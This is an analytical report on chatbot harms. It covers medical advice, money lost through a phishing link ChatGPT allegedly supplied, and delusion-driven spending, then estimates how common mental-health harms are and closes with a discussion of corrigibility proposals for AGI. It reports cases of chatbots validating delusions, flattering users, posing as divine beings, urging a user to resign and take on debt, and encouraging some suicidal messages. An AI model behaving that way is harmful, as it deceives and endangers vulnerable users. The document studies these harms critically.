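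Whether chatbots do more good than harm to people with dangerous symptoms depends on what those people would have done otherwise. Suppose 1,000 people with such symptoms consult a chatbot, which dissuades 10% of those who would have sought care and persuades half of the rest to seek it. If 700 would have sought care anyway, the chatbot keeps 70 at home and sends 150 others to a doctor, so 80 more people get care. If 900 would have sought care anyway, it keeps 90 at home and sends 50 others to a doctor, so 40 fewer people get care. The same replies could therefore save lives in a region with few doctors but lead to more deaths in a city with many.

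The Oxford trial found neither a net benefit nor a net harm for adults in Britain, who have free access to a general practitioner and a telephone line for urgent advice. A similar trial among people without a doctor would better test the argument that chatbots help those who lack access to care, and it might well show a benefit.

That argument doesn't cover the Swiss patient or Bowen Wan. The Swiss patient's specialist had told him where to go if the symptoms returned, and Wan had a neurologist, an appointment and an order for a blood test.

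## Money lost on a chatbot's advice

When someone loses money on a chatbot's advice, the chance of getting it back depends largely on how the money left his hands.

### Payments that someone can reverse

A cardholder can usually dispute a payment for weeks or months, and the card company can take the money back from the seller. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, but mostly while the money is still in the receiving account, and experienced thieves move it on quickly. A cryptocurrency transfer has no institution in the middle to reverse it. *Scammers Use Fake Gemini AI Chatbot for Crypto Scam* (Jungco, 2026) describes a counterfeit version of Google's Gemini chatbot that promoted a bogus "Google Coin" and pressed users for irreversible payments. Washington State's financial regulator warns in its *Investment Scam Tracker* (Washington DFI, 2026) that it cannot help anyone recover lost cryptocurrency.

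The same bad advice might therefore leave a card user two months to notice the mistake and a cryptocurrency user no time at all.

Disputes and recalls mainly help victims of fraud. Someone who hires a programmer because a chatbot praised his business idea gets the work he paid for, so he would probably lose a dispute even if he paid by card. Someone who buys shares on a bad tip can sell them, but only at the current price.

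Other financial decisions can't be undone by reversing a payment. An employee who resigns can ask for the job back, but the employer is usually free to refuse. Someone who cashes in a pension and spends the money has nobody to reclaim it from.

### The link to a counterfeit site

On 12 June 2026, a cryptocurrency holder who calls himself Alex on X lost about $2.1 million after asking ChatGPT in Russian where to exchange sFLR for WFLR, two tokens on the Flare blockchain. According to Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026), the link in the reply led to a copy of Sceptre, a genuine Flare service, at a web address with the right name but the wrong ending.

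Alex connected his wallet and signed the unlimited approval. Within seconds, the thief's program used his permission to withdraw 1,904,513 units of a third token, FXRP, about 1.3% of all the FXRP in existence. An exchange of sFLR for WFLR should not need permission to move FXRP, so the request may have shown that something was wrong, though few people read these requests closely.

The withdrawal can be checked on the public blockchain, but the claim that ChatGPT supplied the link depends on Alex's word. He made that claim on X the day after the theft. VAL traced the funds. CNews' *Русскоязычный пользователь потерял $2 миллиона, перейдя по ссылке в ChatGPT* (2026) describes VAL as a company, while Dexter's *Пользователь потерял 2 миллиона долларов из-за фишинговой ссылки, которую дал ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a researcher's pseudonym.

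Russia's Interior Ministry also told the story to reporters in September, according to РАПСИ's *МВД рассказало о хищении 180 млн руб из-за выданного ChatGPT сайта мошенников* (2026). This adds little, because the article mentions no police investigation and the ministry's version is probably a garbled retelling, in which Alex connected his wallet to the chatbot rather than to the counterfeit site.

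VAL later put similar questions to ChatGPT in several languages and could not get the link again. That is only weak evidence against Alex. Suppose the link appeared in one answer out of 50. The chance that 20 further attempts would all miss it is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

or about two in three. The answer may also have changed since June, if ChatGPT drew on web pages that have since changed or disappeared. Still, nobody independent has confirmed the reply, and Dexter reports that nobody has established how the link got into it. Exame asserts that criminals spread such links across the web for the model to repeat, which is plausible but unproven.

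Only Alex or his wallet software could have stopped the theft before he signed. Once he had signed, it was almost certainly too late for anyone to intervene, even a reviewer who opened the chat a minute later.

Victims of an earlier theft on the same network had more time to prevent it. Shapeshifter Builders' *Incident Report* describes users who gave unlimited permissions over their tokens to what was probably a fake lending service. The thief waited weeks before draining about $202,000, and until then any of the users could have saved their tokens by revoking the permission.

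The best chance to protect Alex may have come before he asked his question. The wallet that received his tokens had been active since 23 April, fifty days before the theft, and had taken in at least four kinds of Flare token, according to Exame. This suggests there were earlier victims, and a report from one of them might have got the site blocked. VAL puts the scheme's total takings at just over $2.2 million, so any other victims probably lost much less than Alex did.

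According to CNews, VAL found some of the money, about 889 units of the cryptocurrency ether, in one wallet and saw another 50 go into Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where funds came from. Swindlers also began writing to Alex, offering to recover his tokens for a fee, and he warned others not to trust them.

This is the clearest example of harm caused by a single reply, because Alex didn't need a long relationship with the chatbot or a change of mind to follow the link. Thefts of this kind also happen without a chatbot, and Exame mentions an investor who lost $999,999 with a single signature.

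### Savings spent over weeks or months

Other people who describe financial ruin lost their money much more slowly, during the kind of delusional conversation described earlier.

Joe Alary, a producer on a Toronto morning show, began by playing with mathematics on ChatGPT and was soon writing code for days at a time. Futurism, citing Slate, reports that by the time his employer emailed to check on him, he had spent nearly $12,000 on code he thought would change the world. He replied that the show might like to do a feature about his work. *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling* (Longmore, 2025) puts his loss at tens of thousands of dollars. Both figures could be right if he kept spending or if the larger one includes other losses.

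Alary's employer had noticed something was wrong, and his reply to the email was a warning sign. His therapist then called the police, and he spent nearly two weeks in an institution. A call like that can limit a loss like his, but the therapist made it after much of the money was gone.

Adam Thomas, a 36-year-old from Oregon, lost his job in funeral planning and emptied his savings over about four months. Believing he was following an "internal compass", he drove into the desert and lived in his van until he ran out of money. He told Longmore that ChatGPT gave him no commands but validated what he already felt. Futurism, however, reports that an AI told him to "follow the pattern" of his consciousness, so it is unclear how directly the chatbot led him to the desert.

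A relative helped Thomas get home in August 2025. Thomas was seeing a psychiatrist for other reasons and had relatives he could turn to, so several people might have intervened sooner if they had read the chats. He has since been looking for work and trying to sell the van to repay his family.

In statements quoted by Longmore, OpenAI called cases involving mental health tragic and said it has taught the model to de-escalate and guide people towards professional care.

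Dennis Biesma, an IT consultant in Amsterdam with no history of mental illness, had the largest reported loss of this kind. Within months of downloading ChatGPT, he had put €100,000 into a start-up based on a delusion, according to a Guardian article quoted in OSnews' *Will AI chatbots be the tobacco of the future*. He went into hospital three times and survived a suicide attempt.

According to index.vn's *AI psychosis leads to EUR100000 loss, divorce and psychiatric hospitalization*, Biesma turned down other work and paid developers €120 an hour, believing that the company could win 10% of the world market. If all of the €100,000 went to developers, it bought about 830 hours of work through a long series of payments, and stopping halfway would have saved €50,000. His wife supported the venture at first but later grew worried. The developers presumably knew what they were building, but they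 were earning money from it and may have had no reason to think that their client was ill.

Hannah Madden, an account manager at a technology company, had used ChatGPT for work since 2024 and began asking it about spirituality in June 2025. Her lawsuit alleges that the chatbot posed as divine beings and urged her to resign and go into debt, according to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025). The complaint quotes it as writing, "You're not in deficit. You're in realignment." If the quotation is accurate, ChatGPT gave her a reason to ignore that she was running out of money.

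Her friends were poorly placed to help because, according to Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing her, ChatGPT had convinced her that they were not real. Her employer might have asked her to think it over for a week, but employers have little reason to suspect a chatbot when they receive a resignation letter. OpenAI answered her suit together with the Shamblins' and the others filed that day. The public has seen only what her lawyers chose to quote, so the complaint is better evidence of what ChatGPT said in particular replies than of how she came to resign.

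All four of these people lost money in stages. Each stage was irreversible, but a friend who stepped in at any point could have protected whatever remained. Alex's loss did not happen in stages, so a friend could only have prevented all of it or none of it.

The evidence that a single conversation has financially ruined anyone is thin. Alex lost a fortune, but the reports do not establish how much he had left, and his word is the only evidence that one chatbot reply led to the loss. The others got into serious trouble over many conversations, and their stories come mostly from their own accounts. The press may have missed other cases, since people hide this sort of loss. Alary told Slate that he had kept his experience to himself because he knew he sounded crazy.

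### Surveys and tests of financial advice

Financial advice is harder to judge by its results than medical advice, because both sensible and reckless investments can make or lose money. If 1,000 people follow a chatbot's sound advice to buy a broad share fund and the market falls the next month, all of them can truthfully say that they lost money by following it.

PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform. In the survey, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. One of several problems with the survey is that Pearl.com has a commercial reason to welcome this result, since people who distrust a chatbot may pay a professional instead.

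With a random sample of 2,000, chance would move the figure by less than two percentage points in either direction. The larger uncertainty is what the roughly 380 people who said yes had in mind. A loss of $101 on a share that later recovered would count the same as a lifetime's savings sent to a swindler. The 19% figure also leaves out how many people gained by following a chatbot's advice and how many lost as much on a relative's. It supports the claim that people act on chatbot advice and sometimes regret it, but it doesn't measure how many were financially ruined.

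A better test would score the advice on what was known when the chatbot gave it. Researchers could write a set of household problems, such as whether to clear a debt before investing, and have financial planners agree on acceptable answers beforehand. They would then need ordinary people to put the problems to the chatbot in their own words, as the Oxford researchers did with medical scenarios. Independent tests of this kind are hard to find for financial advice. Until more exist, there isn't enough evidence to say whether chatbots are generally good or bad at it.

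### Frauds that a chatbot exposed

Chatbots have also helped people discover they were being cheated. Deccan Herald describes a 77-year-old retiree in Bengaluru, India, who lost 6.71 million rupees (roughly $75,000) to a man claiming to be a wealth adviser. The man offered him shares in companies not yet listed on the stock market. The first purchase showed a profit on paper. The demands then grew, and the swindlers eventually offered him a loan to buy more.

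On 1 January they told him to sell one holding at a supposed profit of about 20 million rupees. He asked for 4 million of it in cash, and they refused. This alarmed him. According to the police report, he then looked into the firm with ChatGPT and discovered that it was fraudulent and had many complaints against it. The chatbot confirmed a suspicion he already had, but it may still have saved him a lot of money, because the swindlers had shown no sign of stopping.

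BitDegree's *ChatGPT Exposes $1 Million Crypto Scam Targeting San Jose Widow* describes how Margaret Loke, a widow in California, sent nearly $1 million to a man she had met online. He posed as a businessman and used fake screenshots of profits to win her trust. ChatGPT warned her that the investment was a scam, and she went to the police, who traced the money to a bank in Malaysia.

Both victims got a useful answer, but only after most of the damage was done. If the retiree had asked about the firm in November, before his first payment, he might have lost nothing. That would have depended on whether the complaints were already online, since a chatbot has much less evidence to use when nobody has reported the fraud yet.

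The wording of the question probably mattered too. The retiree was checking whether a firm was honest, while Alex asked only where he could exchange a token. If Alex had also asked whether the site was genuine, ChatGPT might have flagged the incorrect address or wrongly confirmed the link it had just given him.

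## How common these harms are

Individual cases establish that these harms can happen, but not how often they do. To estimate how many happen in a week, multiply the number of users by three rates:

harms per week = users × P(at risk) × P(harmful reply | at risk) × P(lasting damage | harmful reply)

The estimate starts with everyone who uses a chatbot that week, then narrows to the people at risk, then to those who get a harmful reply, and finally to those who act on it and suffer damage that no one can undo.

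Companies have estimated how many users are at risk. Researchers have tested how often chatbots reply harmfully, mostly using invented users. Nobody has measured how often a harmful reply leads to lasting damage. Estimating the total harm means multiplying these three figures, so if the third is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, the total is uncertain by at least as much, however well the other two are known.

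Nearly all the figures concern suicide and mental health. Surveys on medicine and money cover people who changed their medication or lost more than $100 after consulting a chatbot, but they don't establish how many suffered lasting harm.

### Users at risk

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups can overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

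The company got these numbers by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, having outside clinicians review its definitions, and using software to flag matching conversations in ordinary traffic. It warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Small detection errors matter a lot when something is this rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are at risk and the software catches 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000, the count will be 1,500 people, or 0.15%. Nearly half of those would be false alarms, and the count would miss 200 people at risk.

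OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off but did not publish either error rate. The count also covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who hint. If the counting software underrates danger, as OpenAI's blocking software sometimes does, the true share is higher.

The 0.15% is a weekly figure, so the yearly figure is hard to estimate. Over a year, 0.15% of users would be at risk if they were the same people every week, and 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, if they were different people each week.

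OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gave no new estimate of the share at risk. If the number of users has since reached 1.2 billion and the share is unchanged, 1.8 million people a week would be talking to ChatGPT in a way that explicitly suggests they may be planning or intending suicide.

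Many more people discuss their mental health with a chatbot but are not in that kind of danger. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German university clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for this purpose. Some surveys sampled the general population and others only chatbot users, which may account for part of the range.

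#### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define disempowerment as a conversation leaving someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions at odds with their own values. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. One model screened out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

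About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability; the rating guide's example is a user in acute crisis. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at these rates, 100 million conversations a day would include about 300,000 with severe vulnerability and 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

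The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because it counts as agreement a case that the model rated "severe" and a person rated "moderate". The rates for severe cases are therefore less certain than the large sample suggests.

Anthropic's figure of one in 300, about 0.33%, is a share of conversations and covers any severe crisis. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of people and covers only suicidal planning or intent, so the gap doesn't mean that Claude's users are in worse shape.

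The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all the conversations. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a plain-language summary of the study, adds that the people affected were most often users who actively and repeatedly sought Claude's guidance. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up than average, which fits the earlier account of sycophancy.

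### Harmful replies in ordinary use

If 1% of the 1.8 million people at risk got a harmful reply, that would be 18,000 people a week. If 10% did, it would be 180,000. Both percentages are assumptions.

The tests described earlier don't provide a measured rate to replace them, because the results depend on the product and on how hard the researchers made the conversations. The 10% is close to the 9.9% of suicidal messages that received encouragement in the chat logs of 19 people, but those people had come forward because they felt harmed.

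OpenAI has the data for a better estimate, but it did not publish the rate of undesired replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. It reported only that such replies fell by 65%. It did publish rates for a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on these subjects, where its automated test found that the October 2025 model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it cautioned that the error rates did not represent average traffic.

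An undesired reply isn't necessarily harmful. A reply could fall short of OpenAI's standard by leaving out a crisis line and still do the user some good. Clinicians who judged replies for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so even someone with every transcript would struggle to settle on one number for how common these harms are.

### Lasting damage after a harmful reply

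Sharma and colleagues come closest to measuring what people do afterwards. They looked within conversations for signs that users had acted on a distorted belief or taken a step they later regretted. Some users had sent a message Claude drafted, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them.

In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, about 720 (0.048%) showed signs of a distorted belief taking hold, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs of a regretted action or something similar. Sharma and colleagues think both rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to say so. The problem is worse for irreversible harm, since a person who has died can't return to the conversation. However, some regretted actions, such as sending a text message, may do no lasting damage.

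It may also be a mistake to look for the damage done by one reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on testing chatbots' safety, argues that users in trouble tend to drift over days or weeks and that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Small risks add up in that case. If each harmful reply had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to lasting damage, someone who received 500 of them would face a risk of about 5%, or

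1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The table shows how much the estimate can vary. Each cell gives the number of people, out of 1.8 million at risk, who suffer lasting damage in a week.

| Share who get a harmful reply | If 1 in 10,000 of them suffer lasting damage | If 1 in 100 do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 2 | 180 |
| 10% | 18 | 1,800 |

All of the rates in the table are assumptions. The results range from about 100 people a year to more than 90,000, so any single number for these harms relies on a guess about at least one of the rates.

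### Suicides to expect without any effect

With this many users, a great many would die by suicide even if chatbots had no influence at all. The global rate in 2021 was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to UN News (2025), which was reporting figures from the World Health Organization (WHO). For 1.2 billion users that comes to

1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 107,000 deaths a year

or about 2,050 a week. By construction, every one of these people was a weekly user of ChatGPT. The fact that someone used it shortly before dying is therefore about as informative as the fact that he owned a phone.

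Even a conversation about suicide doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced the person. If we also assume that one in ten of these 107,000 people mentioned suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, more than 10,000 families a year could find such a conversation in a relative's account even if the chatbot had changed nothing. The chatbot's replies matter much more than the fact that the conversation took place.

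Chatbots could also have a large effect that the same number doesn't show. If they raised or lowered the suicide rate among their users by 10%, about 10,700 more or fewer people would die each year.

Nobody could detect either change by comparing the number of deaths with 107,000, because the expected number is too uncertain. It depends heavily on who the users are. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives rates of 12.3 per 100,000 for men and 5.6 for women. The lowest regional rate UN News reports is 4.0, for the Eastern Mediterranean, and Africa's is 11.5. Applied to 1.2 billion people, those two rates would give 48,000 and 138,000 deaths. The global rate also includes small children, few of whom use chatbots, so the rate among users may be higher.

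Official statistics are little help so far in measuring these harms. WHO's latest suicide estimates, described in *Suicide data*, cover 2000 to 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In 97 countries, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides, WHO has to estimate the rate with models because the death records aren't good enough. Officials also record some suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent.

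The expected number of deaths makes one corner of the table look implausible. If "lasting damage" meant death, 1,800 cases a week would nearly double the suicide rate among about a seventh of the world's population. Doctors and coroners in countries with good records would probably have noticed that. They would be much less likely to notice 18 a week, which would raise the rate by less than 1%.

WHO also says there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for each adult who dies. At 20 attempts per death, 1.2 billion users would make about 41,000 attempts a week. Even if all these attempts were made by the 1.8 million people in OpenAI's count, only about one in 44 of them would attempt suicide that week. Most people in this group will survive the week whatever the chatbot writes, though a reply can still matter enormously to someone in it.

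### Counts of known cases

The number of lawsuits is easier to find than the number of harms, and it has grown quickly. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) records seven suits in November 2025. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases at the end of January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

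The growth in lawsuits reflects the work of lawyers as well as the frequency of harm. Alice Carrier died in July 2025, but her mother did not sue until the following June. A rising number of suits could come from earlier deaths whose families have only recently discovered the conversations or hired a law firm.

The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of deaths. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Their examples include suicide, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking. The other five were private suits, and only one of them concerns a user's death, that of Mathias Habib.

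Of the remaining four lawsuits, one is a proposed class action about children's data. Tech Justice Law filed two over alleged mental health harms. James Gates filed the last, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her in April, saying the evidence was insufficient.

The coordinated proceeding is similarly mixed. The Superior Court of California's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Hannah Madden's suit about her resignation and debts alongside the Shamblins' suit. In its February update, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement on these cases, arguing that initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

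#### Incident databases

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Five days after its entry on the seven suits, it added another, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), which also describes seven suits in California over suicides and mental health crises. These are almost certainly the same seven, so anyone who adds up the monitor's entries would count them twice.

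The monitor also lists a study as an incident. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how a group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. The group found mentions in the records of 126 patients and judged the notes compatible with harm for 38 of these patients. Eleven of those cases involved delusions and six involved suicidality or self-harm.

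The group stressed that the notes did not prove that a chatbot had caused anything, since nobody knew how these patients would have fared without one. Yet the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) classifies the study as an incident in which chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and suicides. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it does not represent the organisation's official views, but someone who only counts entries would see neither caveat.

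The Danish figures don't give a usable rate either. Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is 0.07%, but staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so most use probably went unrecorded. In NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg, but he also thinks part of the increase came from staff becoming more aware of the technology. He could well be right on both points, and if so, the records understate how common the problem is and exaggerate how fast it is growing.

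#### Deaths that nobody links to a chatbot

Lists compiled from press reports include about 20 users who have died since 2023 after conversations with chatbots, and roughly three quarters of them lived in the United States. Yet 73% of the world's suicides in 2021 occurred in low- and middle-income countries, according to WHO. Americans may use chatbots more, but much of the gap probably comes from where reporters look for cases and where families can afford to sue.

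For a death to appear on such a list, a relative has to unlock the phone, think of opening the chatbot, read the conversation and tell someone. The Shamblins read their son's logs only after his roommate suggested it. Many families will never look, and others will keep what they find private.

The known cases leave out most of the deaths to which a chatbot may have contributed, and include some in which it may have made no difference. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The count of about 20 deaths is far too low to be a useful estimate of the total, but it is enough to justify examining the transcripts.

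### Deaths that chatbots may have prevented

People who feel that a chatbot saved their life have no reason to sue, and their relatives have no death to investigate, so the lists don't include them. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that such people exist. It surveyed 1,006 adult students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that, on at least one occasion, it was almost certainly the only reason they had not done so.

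People mentioned suicide without being asked about it, which makes their answers more convincing than ticked checkboxes would be. If the form had included a question about suicide, more than thirty people might have answered yes.

There are good reasons not to apply the 3% to anyone else. Maples and colleagues invited only people who had used Replika for more than a month, which excluded users who disliked the app and left early. The sample also did not include anyone who had died. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents may have been unusual. Ninety percent of participants were lonely, which is not typical of students.

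The paper is also unclear about what the 3% means. Its summary says Replika halted suicidal ideation in these users, while its results section says the app stopped them from attempting suicide. Far more people think about suicide than attempt it, so these are very different claims.

The thirty students also can't know what they would have done without the app. Many people who come close to a suicide attempt stop on their own, and someone who was talking to Replika at the time might credit Replika. Families face the same difficulty when they argue that a chatbot caused a death.

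If 3% of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users had been saved from an attempt, that would be 36 million people, about 17 times the number of attempts expected among all those users in a year. The rate for chatbot users in general must therefore be much lower. Even a rate a hundredth as high would amount to 360,000 people.

Replika has also changed since the students answered in late 2021, so the survey is weak evidence about the current app. At that time, it gave crisis-line details to people who used certain words about suicide, and clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges. In the recent MIRROR-Eval test described earlier, the app averaged 18 harmful flags per conversation when the simulated user had a suicide plan.

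Stronger evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial of Woebot, a chatbot built to deliver therapy. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, Woebot reduced symptoms of depression by 0.44 standard deviations after two weeks. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who used it would do better than about 67% of those who didn't. This is worthwhile, but the trial measured depression over two weeks, not suicide, and tested a specialised product. The same review cites a test of 29 commercially available chatbots, none of which responded adequately to a crisis.

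In the Danish records, 38 patients had notes compatible with harm, and another 32 seemed to have used chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as for company or to learn about their illness. Comparing these counts could be misleading, because a psychiatrist is more likely to write down that a chatbot reinforced a delusion than that it cheered someone up.

### A study that could measure the net effect

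Most of the published research was not designed to measure how common these harms are. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 relevant articles, including conceptual papers, tests with written scenarios, and studies that correlate heavy use with symptoms. A correlation can't show that chatbot use causes the symptoms, because unhappy people may turn to chatbots more.

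Doctors have begun to publish reports of individual patients. Such reports are the first of three lines of research that Østergaard has called for, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, points out that such evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do. One of the case reports, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, concludes that learning how common these harms are would require studies that follow whole populations over time.

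The most direct test of the net effect would be a randomised trial. Researchers would recruit people who don't use chatbots, offer access to half of them at random, and compare suicides in the two groups. The trouble is the size. Let *p*₀ be the yearly risk without a chatbot and *p*₁ the risk with one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

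7.85 × (*p*₀ + *p*₁) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

people. With *p*₀ at 8.9 per 100,000 and a 20% higher *p*₁, that is about 4.9 million in each group, followed for a year. If the researchers counted suicide attempts instead, at 20 for every death, they would need about 240,000 in each group. Many people in the comparison group would start using chatbots anyway. If that halved the difference between the groups, the trial would have to be four times as large, or nearly two million people altogether.

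Researchers running a trial could also hardly justify, ethically, giving chatbots to people at risk of suicide without having someone watch the conversations and step in. But the harms at issue happen because nobody is watching, so this supervision would prevent many of the events the trial was meant to count.

A developer could learn the effect of harmful replies without running a trial, because a model's replies are partly random. For each conversation in which a user seems at risk, the developer could estimate the likelihood of a harmful reply by restarting the conversation many times, as described earlier. It would then use hospital and death records to compare users who got a harmful reply with users who were equally likely to get one but didn't. Since chance decided who got which reply, any difference in outcomes beyond random variation would be due to the replies.

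This would finally quantify the chance that a harmful reply leads to lasting damage. It would need the users' consent, a country with good medical records, and a developer that keeps its old models and lets independent researchers check the work. It wouldn't measure how much chatbots help people who would otherwise have had nobody to talk to, so the large trial would still be needed to measure the net effect.

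Even a reliable net figure would not show how many people chatbots harm and how many they help. If chatbots prevented 2,000 suicides a year and caused 1,500, the net effect would be 500 lives saved, but a developer that eliminated the harmful replies could save another 1,500.

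## Why correcting the model later does not help the person harmed

Developers often remove harmful replies only after someone has acted on one. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit over Sam Nelson's overdose by saying that he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that the company also said Bowen Wan had used an older version. Later changes to ChatGPT may help people who use it today, but they came too late to help Nelson and Wan.

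Correcting a model after it gives a bad reply does not help the person that reply has already harmed. Some AI safety researchers argue that a system's mistakes are much less dangerous if people can correct it, but this is true only for later users.

### The case for AI that people can correct

Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) compares two ways to design an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could learn and reason about anything. Developers could try to give it human values and let it act on them, or they could make following instructions from the people in charge its only goal. Herd thinks the second approach is safer because nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough. If an instruction-following AGI turns out to be flawed, the people in charge can question it, tell it to stop, and "shut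 down and re-engineer" it.

Max Harms proposed a related design the same year in a series of posts that opens with *0. CAST*, short for "corrigibility as singular target". The AI's only goal would be to help the people in charge find and fix its flaws. Developers could then survive a small mistake in training, because an AI that mostly accepts correction would let them fix its remaining flaws.

Applied to a product that people already use, the argument goes like this:

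1. The developer can change the system after release.
2. Errors come to light.
3. The change arrives before serious harm.
4. Errors after release are therefore tolerable.

Neither Herd nor Harms makes this argument about chatbots. Herd says in the discussion under his post that he means AGI with goals of its own and that the problems of present-day AI are a separate subject. But a company that releases a chatbot and improves it as problems appear relies on a similar argument. Tech Justice Law, describing the complaint over Joshua Enneking's death, accuses OpenAI of a strategy of releasing powerful products "and learning from what happens".

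Herd and Harms also attach conditions that chatbots don't meet. Herd assumes that AI will take months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which gives people time to solve problems "before it's smart enough to make failures deadly". Harms wants the AI's actions to be easy to reverse. He also wants researchers to look for failures while the system is still cut off from the internet and from real adversaries, so most corrections would come before the public used it. OpenAI made some of its most important corrections to ChatGPT when hundreds of millions of people were already using it.

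The argument has had little testing. Wilbin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, reports that essentially no experiments had followed Harms's proposal. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd is less optimistic about how easy his own approach would be, but more confident that developers will try it. Chatbots are much weaker than the technology Harms and Herd have in mind, but they show how quickly people discover errors and how quickly companies fix them.

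### A reply can do its damage before any change

By definition, a later correction to the model comes too late for a person whose harm was completed within a single conversation. The evidence that such harms occur comes from the cases described earlier, not from the definition, and what caused the harm in those cases is uncertain.

Herd's condition about the pace of progress doesn't help here because it concerns how fast AI becomes more capable. The time available to save a user depends on how fast the user acts, and someone can make a fatal decision in ten minutes on the advice of a model that hasn't changed for a year.

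The person who needs the correction also can't correct the model. Herd and Harms both distinguish the principal, the person whose instructions the AI ultimately obeys, from ordinary users. For ChatGPT, the nearest thing to a principal is OpenAI, which can retrain the model but isn't in the conversation. Wan voiced her worries at least 158 times during the conversation, but she could only argue with the chatbot.

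Herd proposes that an AGI check with people before it does anything consequential, as a good employee would ask the boss before committing the whole budget. This would catch many misunderstandings. It would help less when the user wants something dangerous. That user will answer yes to "Do you want me to write this plan?", so the check would have to involve someone else.

Asking more questions may not help either, because a sycophantic model repeats the same mistake for the same reason. Herd estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, and thought this might be enough if the people in charge kept asking. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, three answers in a row would all be wrong only 0.1% of the time, but a sycophantic model's errors aren't independent.

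One commenter on Herd's post raised a similar worry, that an AI can tell people what they want to hear, and that ordering it to be truthful won't do much for people who don't want the truth. Herd replied that he was thinking of a few reasonably sensible people in charge, with the public using only limited versions. That is a fair defence of his proposal, but it doesn't resolve the worry for chatbots, because the public uses them.

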